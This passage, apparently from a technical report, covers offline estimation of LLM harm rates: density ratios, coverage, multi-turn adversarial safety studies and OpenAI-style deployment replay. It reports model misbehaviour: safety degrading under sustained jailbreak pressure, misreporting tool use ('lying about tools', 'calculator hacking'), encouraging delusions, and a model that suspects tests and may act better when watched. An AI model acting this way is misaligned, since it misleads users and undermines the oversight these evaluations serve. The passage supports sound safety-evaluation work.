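Let a turn be one user message and the assistant's answer to it. Write xₜ for the user's message at turn t, yₜ for the answer and cₜ for the prefix of that answer, which includes xₜ and all earlier turns. Let g(xₜ | earlier turns) be the probability that the user writes xₜ after what has come before. Under the target model, a conversation of T turns has the probability

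∏ g(xₜ | earlier turns) · p(yₜ | cₜ),

where the product runs over all T turns. Under the logging model, p₀ replaces p. The user's probabilities appear in both products, so they cancel when we divide one by the other. The density ratio of the conversation is

W = ∏ p(yₜ | cₜ) / p₀(yₜ | cₜ).

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the same product for agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching a website. The website takes the place of the user, and a trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw and did.

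In the original toy problem, the old assistant says "Take two tonight" with probability 0.10 and the new one with probability 0.30. Suppose half the users who get this advice reply that they feel dizzy. The old assistant then tells them to ignore it with probability 0.05, and the new one with probability 0.25. This conversation has a probability of 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025 under the old assistant and 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0375 under the new one. The ratio is 15, the product of the two answers' ratios (3 × 5), because the users' 0.5 is in both probabilities and cancels.

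The cancellation requires users to react to the same text in the same way, whichever model wrote it. Facts that users never mention, such as another illness, don't invalidate it if both models have the same mix of users and receive only the recorded text. But the cancellation fails if the new version attracts different users, or if users trust it more because of its name.

It also fails if users react to something the transcript leaves out. In the health-coaching study by Ozolcer and Bae, answers that took under 10 seconds averaged 4.25 stars, compared with 3.98 for those that took over 30 seconds. With seven users, this is only a hint that speed matters, but a slower model could change what people write next. The log may also omit part of the assistant's input, such as a stored user profile. In that case the user's probabilities still cancel, but the evaluator calculates the assistant's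 probabilities from the wrong prefix.

Even when the cancellation holds, W can become extreme. The KL divergence D of a conversation is the sum of the average divergences at each turn. If each answer contributes 2, as in the earlier example of a mildly changed assistant, D is 10 after five turns and 20 after ten. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule of exp(D) entries then gives a required log size of about 22,000 five-turn conversations or 485 million ten-turn ones. Liu and colleagues measured ratios on four agent benchmarks, and the largest ratio on each differed from 1 by a factor of between roughly 10⁸ and 10¹⁵.

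Estimating the harm of an early answer requires only the ratios up to that answer, since later turns can't affect it. Dropping the later ratios makes estimates for early turns more stable, but it doesn't help estimate harm that appears late.

A developer's advance promise about density ratios also weakens as turns are added. Even if the new model is at most 1.2 times as likely as the old one to give any covered answer, given the conversation so far, a ten-turn conversation of covered answers can become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as likely. If 1% of the old model's ten-turn conversations contain harm, the bound for the new model is 6.2% plus the share of its conversations that are not covered.

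### Coverage lost from turn to turn

Suppose the target model's answer is covered with probability 0.9 at each turn, independently of the other turns. The probability that the whole conversation is covered is then 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for five turns and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% for ten.

| Turns | Conversations covered throughout | Answers covered together with all earlier answers | Coverage needed per turn to keep 95% of conversations covered |
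|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 74% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 59% | 99.5% |
| 51 | 0.5% | 18% | 99.9% |

The uncovered share depends on what the company wants to claim. Over ten turns, it is 65% for a limit on the share of conversations that contain any harmful answer, and 41% for a limit on the share of answers that are harmful. The second figure is lower because early answers in a conversation can be covered even if later ones are not. With either figure, the worst-case bound is far too high to support a release.

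Multiplying average coverage across turns assumes that the turns are independent, and the real share of fully covered conversations could be very different. Suppose conversations last ten turns and average coverage is 90% per turn. If 90% of users ask routine questions that are always covered and the other 10% ask questions that never are, 90% of conversations are covered throughout. If every conversation has exactly one uncovered answer, no conversation is covered throughout. An evaluator should therefore count whole conversations instead of multiplying an average.

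### Which part of the conversation to embed

An evaluator who counts similar outputs as covered must decide what to compare. Embedding only the user's last message and the answer is simple, but it treats conversations that need different advice as the same. "Should I take it now?" followed by "Yes" may be safe for someone who missed a tablet and dangerous for someone who has already taken two.

Users often spread important information over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined conversations from a commercial source and from PRISM, a research dataset. In 30.1% of the commercial conversations and 48.7% of those in PRISM, no single message contained most of the user's distinct content words. An embedding of one message can therefore miss much of what the user wrote, although word counts don't show which words affect harm.

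Embedding the whole conversation includes every message but can dilute the one that matters. If the embedding were a plain average of 20 message vectors, moving one message by a distance of 0.8 would move the average by only 0.04. If that change turned a harmless answer into a fully harmful one, the smoothness constant L would have to be at least 25.

Real embedding models don't weight every part of a text equally either. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared embeddings of full texts with embeddings of their parts. For the model text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the full text had a similarity of 0.87 to its beginning, 0.75 to its middle and 0.73 to its end. In a conversation, the answer being judged is at the end, so an embedding of the whole conversation may underweight it.

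A model's accuracy can depend on a single turn. *TPBench* (2026) used dialogues in which a user changes an earlier request. Deleting the message with the change lowered a model's accuracy by 16.4 percentage points on one dataset and 41.0 on another, while deleting a comparable irrelevant message left accuracy unchanged.

The assistant's own messages can matter as much. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one earlier answer at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and let the model continue with the recorded user messages. They chose conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received all the information at once. On tasks with a right or wrong result, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of 157 conversations. Most replacements changed nothing, so it would also be wrong to treat all turns as equally important. The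 researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, which made it more likely that at least one would succeed by chance.

An evaluator can test an embedding before relying on it. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) inserts or removes passages at the beginning, middle and end of a text and measures how much the embedding changes. For a health log, the evaluator could insert "I have already taken two" at different turns. If the embedding hardly changes, the evaluator needs another way to represent the history.

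One option is to require a match on the medicines, doses already taken and symptoms mentioned anywhere in the conversation, as well as on the details of the answer. Liu and colleagues instead train an encoder on what happens next in logged trajectories, because general-purpose embeddings handle negation poorly. The encoder can learn only distinctions that had visible consequences in the log.

### Harm under persistent pressure

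In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how often models answer safely when a user keeps pursuing a harmful goal. They tested three open models with two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every answer.

For short conversations, the researchers generated two continuations at every message and followed all the branches to the assistant's sixth answer (the eleventh message after the opening request). They repeated this with ten random seeds. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched paths for each model and request to the 51st answer (message 101). The table shows the share of answers labelled safe.

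| Model and request | First answer | Sixth answer | 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A log of first answers would have shown no harm for four of the six combinations. The share of user messages labelled safe generally rose as the conversations went on, so the decline in safety doesn't simply reflect more openly harmful messages. But users can still pursue the original goal with messages that look safe, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of conversation length from the effects of repeated requests or the model's earlier concessions. It used only two requests and one automatic judge, so it shows that safety can decline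 a lot, but not how often this happens.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compared stating a harmful objective in one request with spreading it over a conversation. The comparison used 132 malicious scenarios, a simulated user and an automatic judge. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful content in 9.85% of scenarios with a single request and in 86.36% with several turns. The rate rose from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B and from zero to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini.

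A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the increase. The malicious plans had about four steps on average. If each of four answers independently had the same risk as the answer to a single request, Llama's rate would be about 34% and Qwen's about 3%. The researchers kept only scenarios that naturally divide into at least three stages, so the gap may be smaller for other harmful requests.

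*SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in tests of 17 models that accept images. For the same harmful query, the share of unsafe answers generally rose as the conversation lengthened from a single prompt to as many as eight turns. But other models had written these dialogues in advance, and the researchers had edited out refusals, so some of the tested models might never have ended up in such conversations on their own.

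### Harm in conversations with other users

Most users don't spend 50 messages trying to obtain forbidden information, so these rates can't be used to calculate a harm rate for ordinary use. Vulnerable users are a separate case, because harm can develop without anyone intending it.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusional thinking, linked to chatbot use. The researchers had models write single replies after the recorded messages. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the standard excerpts and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

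For each 100 messages added to the conversation history, replies that supported delusions became about 4 percentage points more common, and replies that built an inappropriate relationship about 6 points. The effects on flattery and on helping with harm were not distinguishable from zero. The researchers selected the excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour, so the rates don't describe average users or even average conversations with these 18 people.

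*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. On average, scores for concerning behaviour rose with the number of turns, but some conversations stayed at low risk and others recovered after an initial rise. Conversations with simulated users without a vulnerability scored significantly lower. The vulnerable users were also instructed to elicit safety failures, so their conversations combine vulnerability with deliberate pressure.

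There is much less evidence for ordinary users. In Ozolcer and Bae's study, average satisfaction ratings among seven students fell slightly, from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from turn 15 onwards. This decline provides little evidence about harm.

The evaluator therefore has to estimate the harm rate at each conversation depth for the product's own users. Suppose 1% of first answers and 4% of later answers are harmful. If 90% of the answers in the log are first answers, the log's harm rate is 1.3%. If later answers make up half of the answers in actual use, the true rate is 2.5%, even if the model hasn't changed. Reweighting by depth corrects this error, but not one caused by a change in what the conversations contain at each depth.

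### Evaluating whole trajectories offline

Methods that use a log to estimate the result of a whole conversation differ mainly in how they treat histories that are not in the log.

| Method | Treatment of an unvisited history | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting whole conversations | Leaves it out, so its harm counts as zero | The logging model could have produced every history the target model reaches |
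| Reweighting each turn separately | Leaves it out and keeps the logged mix of histories | The target model reaches the same histories equally often |
| Replaying logged user messages | Keeps the user's reply to the old answer | The user would have written the same reply to the new answer |
| Learned simulator | Generates a continuation | What the simulator learned from the log holds outside it |
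| Worst-case bound | Counts it as fully harmful | None about what happens there |

Ozolcer and Bae reweight each turn separately, given a summary of the conversation so far, and say they do not claim an unbiased value for long conversations. Xiang and colleagues assume that both models receive the same distribution of prompts. This may be reasonable for the first message, but it generally fails for later ones, because those prompts include each model's own earlier answers.

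Fixed transcripts can also make a new model look better than it is. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for conversations in which models call software functions, places correct earlier answers in the prefix. It warns that models may learn from these answers and score too highly on later turns. Similarly, a log from a safe assistant could give a less safe one good examples to follow.

A learned simulator is meant to supply the missing continuations. Liu and colleagues train one on logged agent trajectories. It converts what the agent sees into a vector, the target agent chooses an action, and the simulator generates a vector for the next observation. Another component predicts the reward. These steps repeat until the simulated task ends. The estimate is the average reward over many simulated trajectories. The target agent never acts in the real environment, but the method needs access to the agent's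 internal calculations, which closed models don't provide.

The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks in a text game. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with real results, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Reweighting whole trajectories gave −0.61, so it tended to rank worse agents above better ones.

Five of the six comparisons, however, ranked only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. In one of these five comparisons, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. A correct ranking also doesn't bound harm, since a simulator that estimated every agent's harm rate at half its true value would still rank the agents perfectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test absolute accuracy or agents whose behaviour lies entirely outside the log, and they give no overall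 bound on the error.

Liu and colleagues' simulator also has a feature that could hide harm. It favours observations after which the target agent would be likely to act as the logging agent did. Even with a perfect model of the log, this guidance would not reproduce the target agent's trajectories exactly, contrary to what Liu and colleagues state, because their formula omits the division by the logging agent's probabilities. With that division, the guidance would average out to a factor of 1 for every observation and have no effect. That fits conversations, where the user's next message, once an assistant has given its advice, doesn't depend on which model will answer it.

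To see the possible effect, suppose 90% of users reply "Thanks" to a piece of advice and 10% reply that they feel faint. Assistants answer "Thanks" with a few stock phrases, so the target model gives the old model's answers an average probability of 0.5. Answers about faintness vary more, and the average is 0.05. At full strength, the guidance would reduce the share of simulated users who feel faint to

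(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 1.1%.

The guidance seems to have helped with ranking in the experiments. In a single run on the shopping benchmark, removing it lowered the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30, perhaps because the guidance had compensated for other faults in the simulator. An evaluator estimating harm should also report the result without the guidance.

Simulated users that write ordinary text are easier to inspect. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) uses one to train a dialogue model on conversations the model takes part in, instead of fixed logs. It also compares simulated users with and without fine-tuning, because a live conversation is of limited use if the simulated user behaves unrealistically.

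In *TurnFlow*, changing the language model behind the simulated user altered pass rates by at most 4 percentage points. Replacing the simulated user with fixed templates raised the overall pass rate by 7 points. Agreement between simulators is reassuring, but they may all make the same errors in simulating how a real person responds to bad medical advice. Liu and colleagues suggest using offline estimates to rank candidates, then testing in the real environment those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.

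## Running the new model on logged prompts

An evaluator who can run the new model can discard the logged answers, use the model to answer each logged prefix again, and label the results. This is simpler than reweighting the old answers or matching new ones to them, because the plain average of the new labels estimates the harm rate without density ratios, embeddings or a smoothness constant.

In the second version of the forgotten-tablet problem, the old assistant never says "Take two tonight", so the log only narrows the new assistant's harm rate to between 0.15 and 0.45. If the new assistant answers the same question 1,000 times, about 300 of its answers will be "Take two tonight". Reviewers will label these as fully harmful, and the average across all 1,000 answers will be about 0.45, give or take 0.03.

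Output support no longer matters, because every answer comes from the target model itself. The log has to provide prefix coverage instead, which means representing the situations in which the new model will have to answer. Let V be the share of future prefixes of kinds that the log lacks, and R the new model's harm rate on the rest. In the worst case, every answer to a missing kind of prefix is harmful, so

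H ≤ (1 − V) · R + V.

With R = 2% and V = 3%, the limit is 4.9%. As with rewordings, a random sample of logged prefixes is enough if future prefixes come from the same distribution. That assumption is more plausible for first messages than for later ones, because the conversation before a later message depends on the model.

Replay requires that the target model exist, that the evaluator be able to run it, and that someone label its outputs. It therefore can't support a promise that a developer makes before fine-tuning. The calculation doesn't use the old harm labels, although they still give the old model's rate for comparison.

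Replay can require few new labels. If the harm rate is 2%, labelling 1,000 new answers gives a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. In the earlier example with truncated weights, 100,000 logged answers left an allowance of 3.5 points, even though fine-tuning had changed the model only mildly. Replay also works for closed models, because it needs only samples, not token probabilities.

### Simulating a ChatGPT release

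OpenAI has tested this approach on ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the deployed model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and remove everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer, in an environment as close to the real product as they can make it.
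3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on their list.
4. They add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each category and use the measured rates as forecasts.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The last step tests the replay but not the graders. If a grader misses the same share of harm before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

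The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content such as hate and 9 mainly for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools. It included only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, developer traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

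The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

There were 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories in each of three releases. Their correlation with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

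Predicting how rates change between releases is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. In 13 cases, the actual rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it drew no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

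The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

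Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The scoring rule gives more weight to common misbehaviour, so the simulation's success in predicting lies about tools roughly cancelled its failure in predicting fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

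The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Evaluators can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods, because they don't know in advance which categories will change. The forecasts registered before release did not reliably beat either baseline. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts favours the simulation (p = 0.047), but it includes a correction that the team made after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the comparison as confirmatory.

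In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 was 21 times too low. A company with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved a model that exceeded it more than threefold. Errors of this size were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 disallowed-content categories and too high in only 2, so a company could not use them directly as upper bounds.

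### Errors from the environment and from old prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product or because the old prefixes differ from the new ones. To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations after release. The error of a forecast is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate).

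Both rates in the first ratio come from replay, so the ratio isolates the effect of the prefixes. The second ratio compares replay with real use on the same kind of prefixes, so it isolates the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel, so a forecast could look perfect even if old prefixes halve a rate and the environment doubles it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the sampling pipeline and the one used in production, which they have since corrected.

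The factor of 2.5 reflects both changes in what users ask and differences in conversation history, since GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier answers while the old prefixes contain GPT-5.2's. This factor is encouraging for a company that replaces one version of an assistant with a similar one, but it comes from one release of one product and is not a guaranteed limit. If the health assistant had a replayed harm rate of 2% and the same error applied, the true rate could be 5%.

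More recent prefixes might reduce this error. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation, so the variation is only weak evidence about users.

The environment also includes safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports rates from replaying prompts through the model alone, and states that rates should be lower in the product, where other safeguards apply. An evaluator has to decide whether the harm rate refers to the model or to the whole product, and replay the prompts through that system.

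Replay can also find behaviour that the old model never showed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of GPT-5.1's answers to GPT-5's prefixes would have found it before release. But this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence of how often the audit would miss others.

### Public conversations as prefixes

An outside evaluator usually has no access to a company's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT prefixes. Using WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

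The logged answers in WildChat come from models several generations older than GPT-5.4, so they would be very poor evidence about its outputs. The prefixes were still useful because people still ask many of the same things, but coverage was weaker for newer uses. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar comparison with more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

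### What the replay leaves out

The simulation regenerates only one answer per conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were looking at average rates across ChatGPT. For the health assistant, replay could show that the new version advises taking two tablets, but not how it handles the consequences.

Tools also make logged prompts hard to rerun. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The evaluator often can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In replays of coding work inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model then compared each replay with the original and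 labelled one as real. At first it chose the replay 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, and Sol received 73. Because both models were given the same tasks, differences in workload don't affect the comparison. Faults in the simulated tools may also partly cancel out if they affect both models equally.

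However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, replay underestimates its harm rate. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, but this doesn't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down. The problem seems smaller for ordinary chats. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, according to OpenAI.

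Old prefixes also can't represent uses that don't exist yet. If the company connects its health assistant to patients' prescription records, users will start asking it to change their repeat orders. The old log contains no such requests, so a larger sample from it would not add any. These requests belong in V, and the company has to estimate their share from another source, such as a small trial.

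A replay can miss rare failures even when the log covers the right kinds of prefix. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI did not expect to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling prefixes that are more likely to lead to failure, then correcting for the oversampling. For example, an evaluator could draw questions about doses ten times as often as they occur and give each answer to them a tenth of the usual weight. This is importance weighting again, but the evaluator knows the ratios exactly because they choose how to sample the prefixes. Oversampling doesn't help with failures that no logged prefix would trigger.

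### Combining logs, experiments and replay

Running the new model on logged prompts produces new answers but not their harm labels. This is a minor obstacle if a reviewer can judge harm by reading an answer, but sometimes harm depends on what the user does next. In those cases, logged outcomes can be misleading, because the people who choose one assistant may differ from those who choose another.

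Suppose the advice "Take it now" harms 2% of users who check the leaflet first and 10% of those who don't. If half of all users check, the average harm rate is 6%. But if the assistant that gives this advice attracts a group of users in which 90% don't check, the harm rate in its log will be about 9.2%. Logging more conversations would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 6%.

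Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, address this problem with three sources of data. The first is a large log in which users chose their own models. The second is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and records the outcomes. The third is a simulator that replays each model on stored contexts. Let r(x, y) be the average outcome in the experiment when users in context x receive output y. The value of a model in context x is then

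average of r(x, y) over the outputs y that the model produces in replay.

Averaging this over contexts gives the model's overall value. Replay shows what each model would write, and the experiment measures outcomes for people who receive it. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to identify the value of each model in the experiment. The log isn't needed for this and can't replace the experiment; it can only make the estimate more precise, for example by providing a first guess at r that the experimental data then correct.

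How much the log helps depends on the size of the experiment. In one test, the task was to recommend the best of several models for summarising each news article. With 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental outcomes, the average loss from choosing a model other than the best was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the log. With 200 experimental outcomes, the log no longer helped: the loss was 0.0121 without it and 0.0128 with it.

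A second test, on software repairs, showed that a method can also learn the wrong features from the log. One method used the log to learn a compact description of each repair, then used the experiment to relate that description to the outcome. It did well when the outcome depended on features such as the size of the change, but fell behind when the outcome depended mainly on whether the repair worked. A description learned from routine health questions could similarly omit the details that make an answer dangerous. Both tests used real model outputs, but Jin and Syrgkanis constructed the logs and experiments by resampling stored results. They measured the quality of recommendations and did not test upper bounds on harm.

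The proof covers single answers, not conversations in which users react and the model responds again. It also requires every output in the replay to be one that the same model could have produced in the experiment. A newly fine-tuned assistant that was not in the experiment does not meet this condition. If nobody in the experiment received the advice "Take two tonight", the data contain no outcome from which to estimate its effect. Replay therefore removes the need for output coverage when a reviewer can label any new answer, but not when the label depends on what happened to users.

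## A coverage claim worked through with numbers

Replay needs someone to label the new answers. A company that has not yet paid for those labels may try to bound the new model's harm rate using the old labels, by measuring how close the new answers are to the logged ones.

The following case is invented. A log holds 10,000 labelled answers from the old health assistant. The company samples 2,000 answers from the fine-tuned version on prompts from the same source. It leaves these new answers unlabelled, and none is identical to a logged one. It embeds each answer with its prompt, scales the vectors to length 1 and measures the Euclidean distance from each new text to the nearest logged text. This distance is at most 0.1 for 70% of the new answers, between 0.1 and 0.3 for 20%, and more than 0.3 for 10%. In each of the two closer bands, the nearest logged texts have an average harm label of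 0.5%.

The evaluator counts the farthest band as fully harmful and treats every other answer as though it lay at the outer edge of its band. The Lipschitz condition then gives

H ≤ 0.70 · min(1, 0.005 + 0.1L) + 0.20 · min(1, 0.005 + 0.3L) + 0.10.

The table shows how many percentage points each band adds to the bound.

| Assumption | Within 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Farther | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
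| Only identical strings count | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100% |
| Neighbours are equally harmful (L = 0) | 0.35 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.5% |
| L = 1 | 7.35 | 6.1 | 10 | 23.5% |
| L = 5 | 35.35 | 20 | 10 | 65.4% |

The rows use the same data and differ only in the assumption. At L = 1, the allowance for distance adds 13 points, although the harm measured near the new answers adds less than half a point. L = 5 is not extreme, since the funding sentence and its negation discussed earlier could require it.

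The evaluator knows the actual distances and can use them instead of the bands' outer edges. If the distances averaged 0.06 and 0.2 in the two closer bands, the bound at L = 1 would fall from 23.5% to about 19%.

Showing that harm is below 1% would require far closer neighbours. The measured 0.5% leaves only 0.5 percentage points for everything else, so the distant share would have to fall from 10% to 0.5% even at L = 0. With no distant answers, L times the average distance could be at most 0.005. At L = 5, the average distance could be at most 0.001, a cosine similarity of about 0.9999995, which only near-identical texts are likely to reach.

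### Sampling error and exceptions

Suppose the 1,800 new answers in the closer bands have 1,800 different nearest neighbours in the log, 9 of them harmful. This gives the estimate of 0.5%, with an exact 95% upper limit of 0.87%. If only 600 logged answers serve as neighbours, each for three new answers, and 3 of those 600 are harmful, the estimate is still 0.5% but the upper limit rises to 1.3%. The other logged answers don't reduce this uncertainty, because the calculation doesn't use their labels.

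Finding no harmful answers would still leave some uncertainty. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* does for side effects in small trials, gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. With 1,800 harmless neighbours, the limit is 0.17%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 1,800 neighbours were spread evenly over ten topics, the limit for each topic would be about 1.7%.

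*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version to bound the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. Its interval is two-sided, which divides the permitted error between the two ends. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after no harmful answers is about 3.7/n.

Both versions require independent labels. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for groups of related prompts, such as variations on a template. If each group has m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, n labels are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, 1,800 labels are equivalent to about 530, and the limit after zero harms rises from 0.17% to roughly 0.57%. This correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends modelling the dependence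 directly for a formal interval.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to group similar prompts in four sets of attacks on language models. They found that treating every prompt as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The correction matters for tests built around known weaknesses. A simple random sample of users' conversations, with one answer from each, doesn't need it, because the draws are independent even when the prompts are alike. Llewellyn and colleagues also weight all groups equally, which would distort a harm rate for real use if some questions are more common than others.

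The sizes of the bands are estimates too. With 2,000 new answers, the distant share of 10% has a margin of about 1.3 points.

Some new answers may also break the smoothness assumption. If up to 2% of the new answers in each neighbourhood do, the earlier formula for exceptions changes a smooth bound of b to 0.98b + 0.02. The next table adds this allowance and the sampling error, at 95% confidence overall.

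| L | Neither | Sampling error | 2% exceptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| 1 | 23.5% | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 5 | 65.4% | 67% | 66% | 67% |

These additions are much smaller than the allowance for distance, but still large for a 1% target. Even with L = 0, no distant answers and no sampling error, a 2% share of exceptions would make the bound 2.5%.

### Where new labels lower the bound most

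Labelling some of the new answers in a band lets reviewers measure its harm rate instead of assuming it. If they label 200 answers and find no harm, the rule of three limits the band's harm rate to about 1.5%. The gain is the band's share of all answers multiplied by the drop in its limit. The table gives this gain in percentage points, ignoring sampling error elsewhere and exceptions.

| Band that receives 200 labels | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 5 |
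|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 | 0 | 6.3 | 34.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| Farther | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

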